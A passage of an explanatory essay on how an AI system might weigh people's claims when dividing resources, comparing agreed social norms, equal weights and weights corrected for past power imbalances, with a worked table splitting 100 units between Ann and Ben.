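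Such norms use facts about roles, rights and needs, so the impossibility theorems about rankings based on utilities alone don't apply to them. They still involve comparisons between people. Anyone who agrees to the exception for deadlines has judged that an urgent need outweighs a partner's wish to go next, and a veto gives one party's objection unlimited weight within its scope. But people make these comparisons in words, which they can understand and dispute more easily than a ratio inside a trained model.

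An agreed norm also differs from an observed one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing social norms are oppressive, so they aren't recommending that an AI copy whatever people do. But their approach requires reaching agreement for every role and deciding who has a stake. Agreed norms also leave gaps. If both partners have urgent deadlines, the rule about turns no longer settles the matter, and the AI again needs some way to compare them.

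### Equal weights and corrected weights

A developer who rejects the learned ratio but still needs numbers can give everyone equal weight or try to remove only the influence of power. Now suppose that Ann's group does need more than Ben's, which justifies a ratio of 1.2, and that past power multiplied this by 1.25, raising it to 1.5. The table shows how the proportional rule would divide 100 units.

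| Weights | Ratio | Ann's units | Ben's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.5 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Corrected by the true factor of 1.25 | 1.2 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Corrected by 1.1, which is too little | 1.36 | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| Corrected by 1.6, which is too much | 0.94 | 48.4 | 51.6 |

Equal weights are easy to explain and check, and the developer does not have to reconstruct the convention's history. In this case, though, Ann's group loses 4.5 units that it needs under them. Equal weights also do not make up for past losses. If 20 earlier divisions went 60 to 40, Ann is 400 units ahead of Ben, and equal shares from now on will not reduce that lead.

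"Equal weights" can also mean different things. Suppose an illness halves the benefit Ben gets from each unit. If units count equally, Ann and Ben get 50 each. If gains in wellbeing count equally, the proportional rule gives Ben about 67 units, because he needs twice as many as Ann for the same gain, while the utilitarian rule gives Ann all 100, because each unit does her more good. A developer who chooses equal weights therefore still has to choose the unit and the rule.

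Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of another problem with giving everyone's opinion equal weight, which is that an AI will learn to ignore a kind of discrimination if most of the people who rate its answers do not notice it. They suggest giving more influence to the people it harms most directly, which amounts to correcting the weights on opinions.

Corrected weights come closest to the right division if the developer knows how much of the ratio is due to power. The developer can't learn this from the convention, since any split of the 1.5 ratio into need and power fits the same divisions. The estimate has to come from other evidence, and the people who make it will have considerable power themselves.

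A correction for a whole group can also affect people it wasn't meant for. Most of Ann's group may never have had a good fallback, although they benefited from being associated with people who did. If the AI lowers the whole group's weight, a poor member of that group could lose units to a rich member of Ben's. Correcting person by person would avoid this, but the AI would need to know a lot about everyone's private circumstances.

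Without good evidence that needs differ, equal weights are the better starting point, because people can see what the AI is doing and argue for exceptions. Correcting the learned ratio makes sense when other evidence shows what caused an inequality and roughly how large the effect was. In either case, the learned ratio is still useful because it shows what people expect, and therefore who will lose from a change.

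A developer may also be able to address the cause of the inequality without changing the weights. If people in Ben's group could count on 3 units whenever a bargain failed, they would do better by holding out for 5 once half of Ann's group, rather than four-fifths, had stopped demanding 6. An AI service could similarly guarantee a decent minimum to anyone who rejects the division it proposes. Ben could then refuse 40 without risking ending up with nothing, so if he accepted it, that would be better evidence that he thought it fair.
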